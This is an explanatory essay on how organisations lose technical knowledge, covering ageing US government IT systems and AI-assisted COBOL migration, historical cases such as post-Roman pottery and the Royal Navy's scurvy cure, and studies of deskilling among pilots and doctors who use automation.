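GAO's scores measure how obsolete a system is, but not how many people understand it. A 60-year-old system with a stable team could be in better health, by Naur's standard, than a ten-year-old one whose contractor has left. GAO's list also omits any system that an agency did not put forward. For almost a decade, GAO has asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify their old systems. The office has not done so, and the full extent of the problem is unknown as a result.

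In January 2023, about a third of the applications at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) were legacy systems, some of them 64 years old. A Treasury inspector reported in 2024 that the IRS had no specific or long-term plans for 191 of the 231 legacy systems it had identified. The IRS had marked 107 systems for retirement but had specific plans for shutting down only two of them.

In a similar exercise in 2019, GAO had chosen ten critical systems. Every agency it told to write a modernisation plan had done so by April 2024, but by February 2025 agencies had finished only three of the ten projects. They expected to complete most of the others within a few years, but Health and Human Services did not expect to finish until 2035, and Homeland Security had no date. Agencies did better on the full list of 65 systems from which GAO had chosen the ten. They had finished 28 and were working on 34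 more. Agencies can replace old systems, but they seem to take longest over the most critical ones.

In September 2024, GAO reported that 105 of the 138 air traffic control systems at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. Fifty-eight of these had critical effects on the safety and efficiency of American airspace. The FAA could not get some parts, had fewer people with expertise in the outdated technology, and had more traffic to handle. The 105 include systems that the FAA may still be able to sustain, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of the network is about to fail.

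The FAA takes more than 12 years on average to complete a replacement after planning it. A technician who is 55 when such a project begins will be 67 when it ends, so the agency has to train people on equipment it has already decided to scrap. By April 2025 the FAA had fully carried out one of the auditors' seven recommendations and part of another. In July 2025 the Department of Transportation's aeronautical information system appeared among the 11 worst systems. Suppliers no longer supported some of its hardware or software, and its replacement was due in 2030.

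### When the replacement is late or fails

An organisation short of staff can get stuck, because it needs the same people to run the old system and to help build the new one. The American office that manages federal student aid was trying to replace systems on which it had spent about $1.3 billion, but delays kept it from retiring two of them. Keeping one of these longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million. Officials blamed the delays partly on staff shortages and excessive workloads. The Government Accountability Office also criticised the office's cost estimates, schedules and project management, so more staff might not have been enough to prevent the delays.

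The Department of Veterans Affairs has had even more trouble with its medical records. After 2001 it tried three times to modernise its old record system and abandoned each attempt because of poor planning, high costs and slow progress. It began a fourth attempt in 2017, using a commercial product. The first hospital started using it in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. The department halted the rollout in April 2023 after veterans and clinicians complained that the system was not meeting expectations. It installed the product at one more hospital in 2024 and announced that December that it would resume the wider rollout. GAO reported in March 2025 that users at the first five sites had become more satisfied over three years but were still generally unhappy.

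The department spent more than two decades trying to leave a system that most of its hospitals still needed. Each failure extended the time it had to keep people who understood the old software. The first three attempts failed mostly for managerial reasons, as with Fogbank and the Astute submarines, and there is no evidence that lost knowledge caused the three failures. But the fourth attempt shows a risk in Naur's advice to start afresh, because a new program that works can still fit badly with what its users do every day.

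### Translating the code

AI companies now offer another way out. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that organisations using its tool Claude Code could modernise COBOL systems "in quarters instead of years". It argued that understanding old code had always cost more than rewriting it, and that AI makes the understanding cheap. The tool reads the whole program, traces how data moves through it, writes descriptions of what it finds and then translates one component at a time. The post is an advertisement and gives no results from a completed project. Investors nonetheless took it seriously, and it wiped $40 billion off the market value of IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that run much of the world's COBOL, according to the introduction to Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*

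"Modernisation" covers several jobs, and the line of code about office 47 shows how they differ. A programmer can translate the line into another programming language without knowing why it exists. The same is true of proving that the new version behaves like the old one, although the proof must cover every payroll that could ever arise. Deciding whether to keep the line does require knowing why it exists. AI may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

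The evidence of progress is strongest for translation. AI models at first found old languages hard because the languages' owners had published little code to learn from, a scarcity that also troubles human recruits. In October 2026 OpenAI published tests in which models had to write a working database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the share of tests that the resulting programs passed.

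| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% |
| Visual Basic | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Average of all 20 | 26.8% | 87.4% |

OpenAI also asked models to translate COBOL programs into modern languages without changing what the programs did. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly and 97.9 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

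At a success rate of 97.9 per cent, a bank with 1,000 programs of similar difficulty would get about 21 faulty ones, and the hard part would be finding them. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a translation that rounds a number where the original cut off the extra digits. If the interest on an account comes to £10.019, the old program pays £10.01 and the new one £10.02. Nothing crashes, but across a million accounts the difference would average about half a penny each, or £5,000 every time the program ran. Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* reports that OpenAI says production software still needs expert review and testing against the system's business rules.

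Models scored lower on an outside test, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which measures whether they can rebuild working programs in another language. At the end of October 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.74 per cent. The two tests used different programs, so OpenAI's result may still be right, but the gap shows that success depends heavily on which programs a customer has. Vals AI has since revised its test suites, so faults in the tests may also have caused some of the failures.

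IBM replied to Anthropic's post the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, argued that the programming language is the least of the difficulties. A COBOL program on a mainframe relies on IBM's operating system, databases, security software and transaction software, which IBM has tuned to its hardware over decades. Besides translating the code, a team that moves the program elsewhere must redesign the data, replace those services and make sure that no payment disappears if a machine fails while processing it.

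IBM has an obvious interest in keeping customers on its mainframes, but the technical point is sound. Thomas concedes, however, that about 40 per cent of COBOL runs on other kinds of computer, which limits how widely the point applies. IBM and Anthropic agree that AI makes old code easier to read. One IBM customer, a social insurance organisation, used IBM's AI tool to look for superfluous COBOL code and cut the time this took from about eight hours to nearer 30 minutes. An agency could use such tools to keep a COBOL system going with fewer specialists and so put off replacing it, but it would still depend on IBM for the mainframe.

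### Recovering what the code is for

An AI model that reads old code has to infer connections that the programmers did not record. In an example from Cognition (2026), a company that sells an AI programmer, one COBOL program calls a customer's tax number CUST-TAX-NUM and another calls the same value WS-FIELD-01. The only link between the two names is that both refer to the same position in the computer's memory. Before changing the format of tax numbers, someone has to trace the value through every program that uses it, and one wrong identification makes the later changes wrong too.

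This is laborious work, but all the information is in the code, so AI should be well suited to it. *LegacyCodeBench*, a test based on 200 real COBOL programs, measured how well AI systems could document what the programs do. The five systems tested scored between 86 and 92 per cent, and they included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. Rosenbaum, whose company Swimm also sells software for analysing COBOL, objects that capturing most of the business rules is not enough if the missing ones are needed. That is true, but the retired maintainer's memory was incomplete too, and the AI's documentation should be judged against what the organisation can find out today by other means.

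The code may not show why a rule exists. An AI model could find that office 47 gets paid early and that a tax form depends on it, and it could search old memos and emails for the reason if the organisation had kept them. Otherwise it could only guess, and a plausible guess might be worse than no explanation. Anthropic leaves this work to the customer's own COBOL engineers, who in its account supply the knowledge of regulations, business priorities and acceptable risks, and decide whether the tests are good enough. But the demand for the tool arose because such engineers were disappearing. An organisation that still has a few of them can use AI to question them systematically and record their answers. If it waits until they have retired, it will get a good description of its software but few of the reasons behind the rules.

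Naur's definition suggests a practical test of whether an AI model has the theory of a program. If the model can explain the program, justify its parts and propose changes that the original programmers would recognise as fitting the design, it has what Naur said a programmer needs. Naur might have denied that a machine could have such a theory, because he thought that theories belonged to people and that rules could not capture the resemblances on which good changes depend. But he was arguing against the idea that programming follows fixed rules of procedure, and current AI models were not written as lists of such rules. His compiler case would make a good experiment, in which a model receives the program text and documentation, attempts the extension, and has its work judged by the compiler's original programmers. Tests that only check a program's output would not be enough, because Naur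 argued that many changes produce the right output and still damage the design.

If models pass such a test, the lack of human COBOL experts will matter much less. An organisation would not lose its understanding of the code when people retire, because a new model could read the same code. But the organisation would depend on continued access to a capable model, and its programmers might lose practice as they let the model do the work.

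### Proving that the new system does what the old one did

Organisations usually check a new system by testing it. Anthropic recommends running the old and new code side by side and comparing their outputs, which is sensible while the old system still works. But tests cover only the cases tried. A program that takes two nine-digit amounts has a billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32,000 years. A rule that applies only to a rare kind of pension, or only in leap years, can easily go untested during a month of parallel running.

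Formal verification avoids this limit. An engineer states a property of the program mathematically and constructs a proof that it holds for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step. The method has traditionally been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A proof also covers only the property the engineer stated. A payroll program proven never to crash could still pay the wrong pension. To prove that a translated system matches the original, engineers would need an exact mathematical description of how the old language behaves, including how it rounds numbers, and of the databases and other services the original relies on. Thomas's objection applies here too, since much of what a mainframe program does depends on software outside it.

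The old program can serve as the specification for its replacement. Engineers can prove that the new code follows the same rules without knowing what the rules are for, so a proof of equivalence is possible even when everyone who understood the system has gone. Such a proof would remove the danger that the translation changes someone's tax bill unnoticed. But an equivalent program would also keep every mistake and obsolete rule, including the one that pays the staff of office 47 a day early. Later changes would be easier because many more programmers can read the new language, but the organisation might still not know which rules it needs.

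## How often technologies are lost, and whether they come back

Researchers studied Fogbank, the Astute submarines and the Treasury's tax programs because something had gone wrong with them. We cannot use cases chosen for that reason to estimate how common such losses are or how many last. A sceptic may suspect that people nearly always keep the technologies they need, or soon recover them.

### The case that losses are rare

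Fortier-Dubois (2023), in *We Rarely Lose Technology*, reviewed almost every commonly cited example of a lost technology and concluded that few were actually lost. Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as lost when people can no longer make something that people in the past could make. This normally happens only when all knowledge of the method has disappeared from books, files and memories.

Most of the famous examples of lost technology are not real losses. Archimedes almost certainly never burned Roman ships with mirrors. The Incas fitted stones together precisely because they were very skilled at cutting stone, and a sufficiently motivated person could presumably learn to do the same. Nobody knows the exact recipe for Greek fire, the incendiary weapon that the Byzantine Empire introduced around 672 and kept secret, but modern armed forces have napalm. A few real losses remain, such as the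 method that Girolamo Segato, a nineteenth-century Italian, used to preserve human tissue by mineralising it. He destroyed his notes shortly before he died.

According to Fortier-Dubois, technologies are rarely lost because people write down how the ones that matter to them work, and later engineers can take surviving objects apart and copy them. The technologies that do disappear are therefore mostly ones that nobody wants any more. Fortier-Dubois makes an exception for small, isolated societies such as Tasmania's.

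*Technically Lost*, an essay on the history of technology, reaches a similar result after a longer search. It describes how readers tried to refute the writer Kevin Kelly's 2011 claim that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. They suggested examples such as eight-track tape players and Roman boarding bridges, but all of them turned out to survive somewhere. The essay sorts dozens of candidates and finds only one technology that is lost and arguably never equalled, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium.

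These searches are good evidence against the romantic idea that past civilisations had great secrets that are now lost. They are less informative about maintenance capacity, because a society can lose the ability to make or maintain a technology long before all knowledge of it disappears. By Fortier-Dubois's definition, Britain's analogue telephone network will not be lost while a retired engineer still has the manuals. *Technically Lost* calls technologies in this condition "withered". Nobody makes or uses them any more, and people understand them in theory, but the tacit knowledge has gone and restarting production would mean slowly rebuilding skills or factories.

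The count also depends on what we accept as the same technology. Damascus steel, famous for its patterned sword blades, went out of production around 1903. Fortier-Dubois counts it as recovered because metalworkers can now produce its pattern and sharpness. *Technically Lost* reports that nobody can reliably reproduce the original, partly because the ores that supplied its trace elements have run out. Which standard is more useful probably depends on whether someone wants to buy a sword or restore an old one.

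### Losses that left no record

Both searches began with technologies that somebody remembered, so neither list could include a technique that disappeared along with every object and text that showed it had existed.

Such losses could be numerous. According to *Technically Lost*, perhaps 98 to 99 per cent of Greek and Roman literature from the millennium after the seventh century BC has disappeared. A technique described in only one text would have had a 1 or 2 per cent chance of reaching us in writing. Even if ten texts had described it, and each survived or perished independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 10 to 18 per cent. Many techniques were never written down. According to a University of Houston essay on old concrete, the scribes of kings and emperors did not record craftsmen's methods.

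A whole industry can be forgotten. Between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, craftsmen in the Middle East printed texts from cast tin plates. People later forgot this industry so completely that historians discovered it only recently.

Small losses of technical knowledge may happen all the time. An engineer who designs ammonia plants writes in the Mises Institute's *Technology Lost* that know-how disappears almost continuously because engineers leave behind their designs but not always the reasons for them. This is one person's experience, but it matches what Naur observed about computer programs.

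Unrecorded losses were probably less important, on average, than recorded ones, because a technique that thousands of people used in hundreds of towns would have left more traces than one workshop's secret. The historical record therefore probably understates the number of losses much more than it understates the harm they did.

### Recoverable, but not in time

Later engineers can often recover a technology, but it may take them years. *Technically Lost* describes how NASA engineers returned in 2013 to the F-1, the engine that had powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. They had all the design documents but still had to re-engineer the F-1 almost entirely. Workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody recorded, and at least one bolt needed its own special tool. The original designers had built and tested one version after another until the engine was good enough,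 without fully understanding some of its behaviour.

Nobody was waiting for an F-1 engine in 2013, so the delay did little harm. A delay would matter for equipment in daily use, even if the technology could eventually be recovered. Suppose a hospital has enough spare parts to keep its infusion pumps running for three years, and the manufacturer has closed. Patients will notice nothing if engineers can re-create the parts in two years, but if it takes five, the hospital will have no pumps for two years unless it can buy another kind.

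In a Hacker News discussion of *We Rarely Lose Technology* (2025), one commenter used the example of a magnetic sensor to illustrate a danger for products with few customers. A handful of university laboratories buy the sensor, which contains an unusual magnetic material whose manufacturer sells mainly to makers of hard disks. When computers stop using hard disks, the manufacturer closes the production line, and the sensor becomes impossible to make even though the laboratories still want it.

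The laboratories use too little of the material to keep the production line open. If the smallest batch worth making is a tonne and all the laboratories together use two kilograms a year, one batch would last them 500 years. The commenter thought that for a few decades somebody could restart production if the survival of the world depended on it, but that after that the people who knew how would be dead and the documents scattered. Another commenter replied that there are many other sensitive magnetic sensors, and that papers describing how they work will survive. This is convincing for sensors, but it does not help a user whose equipment accepts only the old part, or one who learns of the closure after the last batch has sold out.

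### Pottery and iron in post-Roman Britain

In the fourth century, large pottery centres supplied Britain with huge quantities of good, cheap pots. In the early fifth century, after Roman rule ended, potters there stopped using the wheel, and most of the new hand-made pots were basic and crumbled easily. The wheel did not return for almost 300 years, according to Ward-Perkins (2005) in *A Return to Prehistory?*, an excerpt from a book on the fall of Rome. Building in mortared stone or brick also disappeared for centuries.

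The rich still had fine things. Early in the seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo in eastern England buried a ruler with superb gold and garnet jewellery made in Anglo-Saxon England. The grave also held a wheel-made pottery bottle, almost certainly an imported luxury. Ward-Perkins observes that in Roman times such a bottle would have been unremarkable even in a peasant's house.

Ward-Perkins presumes that too few customers remained to support specialised potters, though he admits this is hard to believe of a tool as useful as the potter's wheel. Some invented figures make it easier to believe. Suppose a potter with a wheel and a kiln makes 10,000 pots a year, and a village breaks 200. The potter needs fifty villages as customers, safe roads, and a convenient means of payment, such as the coins that the imperial government stopped sending to Britain in the decade after 400. If the potter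 can reach only two villages, they will buy 400 pots a year, which is about two weeks' work. That is too little to live on or to train an apprentice with, and each household may as well shape its own pots by hand.

The pots suggest that trade failed first and skill soon afterwards. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming, an archaeologist and a historian, describe "slightly odd" pots from the years around and after 400. Local potters seem to have been copying familiar Roman types that no longer arrived from distant workshops. Many of these potters still had wheels and kilns, but they got the shape, clay or finish a little wrong. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, some of the last potters prepared their clay poorly or fired it badly, and the last kilns were inexpertly lined. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming conclude that craft knowledge was disappearing in the generation after 400. The timing is approximate,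 because archaeologists date Roman pots by the coins found with them and nobody knows how long people kept using old coins.

People still knew how to make good pots when the industry began to fail. They lost the skill because they stopped making pots for a living, as happened with the shipyard workers of Barrow when submarine orders ended.

Metalworking seems to have lasted longer, at least in places. Boston College's *School Notes* (2021) summary of Fleming's book lists iron and copper smelting among the skills that largely disappeared. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* by measuring metal pollution in a column of sediment from an old river channel, 500 metres from a Roman town in Yorkshire. Iron pollution fell only slightly in the early to mid-fifth century. It rose until the middle of the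 sixth, then dropped sharply, perhaps because of plague.

Loveluck and colleagues infer that some communities kept using Roman metalworking methods through the supposed collapse. Their dates before about 1100 are imprecise, though they trust trends that last several decades. The pollution comes from both smelting new iron and working existing metal. The close match between iron and arsenic that is typical of smelting centres begins only in the sixth century, so fifth-century smiths may have relied partly on Roman scrap. Even so, the difference from pottery makes sense, because farmers had no good substitute for iron blades, while households could manage with hand-made pots. Yorkshire smiths also had ore and coal nearby.

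Both sides of the argument can cite post-Roman Britain. Sceptics can point out that humanity never lost the potter's wheel, because potters in the Rhineland and southern Italy kept using it. But about ten generations of Britons went without it. Fortier-Dubois suggests that people in such places lost Roman techniques because they no longer cared about them and had more pressing concerns. This uses the word "care" too broadly. A family may still want a sound pot even if it cannot buy one because the potter has gone out of business. If we count every such loss as indifference, no loss could count against the claim that people keep what they care about.

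Skills that survived abroad helped recovery. Bede, a monk at the monastery of Wearmouth and Jarrow in northern England, recorded how its founder brought masons from Gaul in the 670s to build a stone church, and then glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English. By about 700, trade with the Continent had grown again and Ipswich had a substantial industry making wheel-turned pottery.

### Roman concrete

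Roman builders mixed burnt lime and volcanic ash with water and rubble to make concrete that has lasted nearly 2,000 years in some buildings. The dome of the Pantheon in Rome weighs about 4,500 tonnes and is still the world's largest unreinforced concrete dome.

It is unclear how far Roman concrete technology was lost. As the western empire broke up, volcanic ash may have become hard to obtain, and builders had fewer customers for huge domes. But medieval masons used mortar in their cathedrals, and a University of Houston essay reports that a great deal of medieval concrete would easily meet today's standards. The Roman architect Vitruvius had described the main ingredients in a book that survived. Builders probably stopped using one very good recipe on a large scale, rather than losing all knowledge of how to make concrete.

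Scientists are still working out why Roman concrete lasts. Admir Masic, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that lumps of lime in the concrete allow it to repair itself (Fortune, 2023). When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of the lime, which then hardens again and fills the gap. Earlier observers could easily have taken the lumps for careless mixing. If Masic is right, Roman concrete resembles Fogbank, in that an apparent flaw was useful and the written recipe did not explain it.

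Modern concrete has held up dams and bridges for more than a century, so engineers could do what the Romans did with concrete long before they could explain the Roman material. Fortier-Dubois argues that they can also make concrete last much longer than it usually does, but that customers prefer a cheaper kind that lasts for 30 or 40 years. Comparing modern buildings with surviving Roman ones is also unfair, because the bad Roman buildings fell down long ago. Haseltine, in *The Curious Case Of Rome’s Unbreakable Concrete*, adds that most of the surviving structures stand in mild climates and contain no steel. Mixing lime hot, as the Romans may have done, is also less safe for workers and makes steel reinforcement harder to use. The Roman method may be worth copying in places, but losing it has not held back modern construction.

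### How the Royal Navy lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, makes old wounds open and gums bleed, and it kills if untreated. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. By 1799 lemon juice was standard issue in the Royal Navy, and scurvy almost vanished from its ships.

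Lemon juice prevented scurvy, but nobody knew about vitamins, and many doctors thought the acid in the juice cured the disease. Around 1860 the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Lime juice has only about a quarter of lemon juice's power to prevent scurvy, and the way suppliers processed and stored it destroyed much of that. Because lime juice is just as sour, doctors who believed the acid was the cure had no reason to expect the change to do harm.

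For years hardly anyone noticed the problem, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors who reached port every few weeks got enough vitamin C from fresh food. It became apparent on polar expeditions. In 1876 scurvy forced a British Arctic expedition to return early, although the men had drunk lime juice on board. Some doctors then concluded that citrus juice had never worked against scurvy and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. When scurvy broke out on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition in 1902, its doctors suspected the tinned food.

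Recovery began by accident in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers studying another disease, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most animals, can't make their own vitamin C, so researchers could now use them to compare foods directly. By the early 1930s chemists had isolated the vitamin. According to *Technically Lost*, the navy's cure was in effect rediscovered in the early 1900s, about half a century after the switch to limes.

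Neither of Fortier-Dubois's safeguards prevented this loss. The cure was important and well documented, lemons were still available, and the navy never stopped caring about scurvy. It lost the cure because it changed an ingredient without knowing which part mattered, at a time when the change produced no visible failures. The wrong explanation made the switch look safe and later led doctors to doubt the original evidence. The colonies that grew limes also played a part, since the navy might never have switched without them.

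### Tainter's theory of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of how whole societies lose capacity in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and public works, all of which need food, labour or taxes to sustain them. People tend to start with the solutions that work best and need the fewest resources, so later additions bring less benefit for the same resources.

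Suppose a kingdom employs officials to run its irrigation, and every thousand of them eat 20,000 sacks of grain a year.

| Officials | Extra grain harvested (sacks) | Grain the officials eat (sacks) | Net gain (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |

The third thousand add 10,000 sacks to the harvest and eat 20,000. A real government may hire them anyway, because it faces an urgent threat or cannot see the totals. A society in this position has little in reserve, so an invasion or a run of bad harvests that it would once have survived can break it. Taxpayers may also decide that the state is no longer worth defending. Tainter therefore regards collapse, a rapid loss of complexity, as partly a way of saving money.

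Tainter applied this to the western Roman Empire. Plunder covered the cost of its early conquests, but later emperors had to pay for the defense of long frontiers out of yearly taxes. They reduced the silver in the coins and demanded more from farmers, many of whom abandoned their land.

The theory predicts that a collapsing society will lose the skills that need large markets and a working state, and keep those that small communities can support. Post-Roman Britain fits this fairly well, since large-scale pottery disappeared and some local ironworking survived. The theory is less able to explain how far Britain fell. Ward-Perkins finds that it sank well below its pre-Roman condition. Before the conquest in AD 43, southern Britain had regional pottery industries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements, and it did not reliably have any of these again until about 700. If collapse merely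 removed complexity that was no longer worth maintaining, we might expect Britain to have returned to roughly its pre-Roman condition.

A likely reason is that cheap Roman goods had replaced the older local industries. When the Roman system failed, Britons could not fall back on Iron Age pottery because nobody had made it for centuries. Tainter's theory explains why a state might become too expensive, but the earlier loss of local industries is also needed to explain why ordinary people lost so much when the state collapsed.

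Roman concrete fits the theory only loosely. Few medieval rulers could pay for a Pantheon, but good mortar survived. The Royal Navy's loss of its scurvy cure does not fit at all, because it happened while Britain was the world's strongest naval power and had little to do with a shortage of money. The theory is also difficult to prove wrong, because the benefit that a society gets from its complexity is hard to measure. Without such a measure, a historian can say after any collapse that the returns must have been falling.

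### How long the losses lasted

| What people lost | How long | Harm | Route of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Almost 300 years | Most households had only crude, fragile pots | Trade revived, and potters at Ipswich could sell in quantity |
| Roman concrete | More than 1,000 years for the full recipe, but perhaps no gap for good mortar | Probably small | Engineers developed other concretes, and scientists then studied Roman samples |
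| The navy's cure for scurvy | About 50 years | Illness and deaths, mainly on polar expeditions | Experiments on guinea pigs, then the isolation of vitamin C |
| The F-1 rocket engine | About 40 years | Little, because nobody needed it | Engineers studied surviving engines and redesigned the parts |

The difficulty of a technology does not explain how long people went without it. The potter's wheel is far simpler than a rocket engine, and a British traveller could have seen one at work in the Rhineland, but a potter with nobody to sell to had little reason to learn to use it. In the case of scurvy, the navy always had a need for a remedy and access to the ingredients, but it lacked a quick way to tell a good remedy from a bad one. Giving lemon juice to half of a single ship's crew and lime juice to the other half, on a long voyage without fresh food, could have exposed the mistake within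 months.

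## What automation does to the skills of the people who use it

The shipyard workers at Barrow lost practice because submarine orders stopped. Automation can deprive people of practice even while the work continues, because a machine does it and they only watch. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this leaves people badly prepared for the tasks they still have.

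### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers often automate a process because they think human operators are slow and unreliable. They give the machine every task they know how to automate and leave the operators the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

An experienced operator who controls a chemical reactor's cooling by hand can bring the temperature to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Once an automatic controller makes the adjustments, the operator may go from working the valves several times an hour to touching them only twice a year. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator may then have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. If the temperature starts to swing, it is hard to tell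 whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often. People develop this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this.

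Watching the machine is difficult too. Even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. The computer may also make decisions faster than a person can and take more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

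Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run such plants by hand, and that later supervisors would lack this experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

The paper contains no measurements of how much skill operators lost. It also combines three effects that later researchers have studied separately:

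- **Skill decay:** people who could once do a task get worse at it without practice.
- **Failure to learn:** newcomers never acquire the skill because the machine does the work they would have practised on.
- **Failure to notice errors:** people can no longer tell when the machine is wrong.

Medical researchers use similar categories. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first two deskilling and never-skilling, and adds mis-skilling, in which clinicians adopt the machine's mistakes.

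### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' mistakes. They also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made some instruments give false readings.

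The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which tells a pilot how to steer, switched off. They did not make significantly more errors without these aids during the arrival and approach. They had much more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight or work out what was wrong.

| Task | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
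|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a navigation beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Hold the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold the assigned heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 |

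Nearly all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. They made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next, tasks the navigation computer normally does for them.

The study's main weakness is that nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. Skill decay is a good explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots said they had practised extensively with beacons in training and none had kept it up. It is a less certain explanation for the trouble with instrument faults, because three pilots did not report much early training in dealing with puzzling readings, and some may never have been good at it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a mathematical model of how people come to depend on AI, treats a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of skill, which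 assumes that nearly all of them would once have passed.

According to Casner and colleagues, a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Two studies more than forty years apart thus suggest that thinking skills fade faster than well-learned physical ones. Many people who worry mainly about pilots' manual skills would expect the opposite.

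Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the navigation computer was on, compared with 5 per cent when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their skills by following what the computer is doing, but it is also possible that weaker navigators find the computer harder to follow.

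### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths that could become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

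In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI on randomly chosen days to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed growths in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without it.

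But the clinics did not introduce the AI at a random time, and other things changed around then. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which meant the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

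The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using it found growths in 25.3 per cent of patients, also a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for only half of the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it had already come to rely on it.

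Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this argument to dismiss the possibility that the doctors' ability had drifted for some other reason. They suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A lapse of attention would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it should be much quicker to correct.

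Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. In 4,712 examinations over three years, detection without AI did not fall. This is a useful comparison with Poland because the centre used AI regularly throughout. But the doctors also had three years to improve, which could have hidden a small loss.

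*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
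|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
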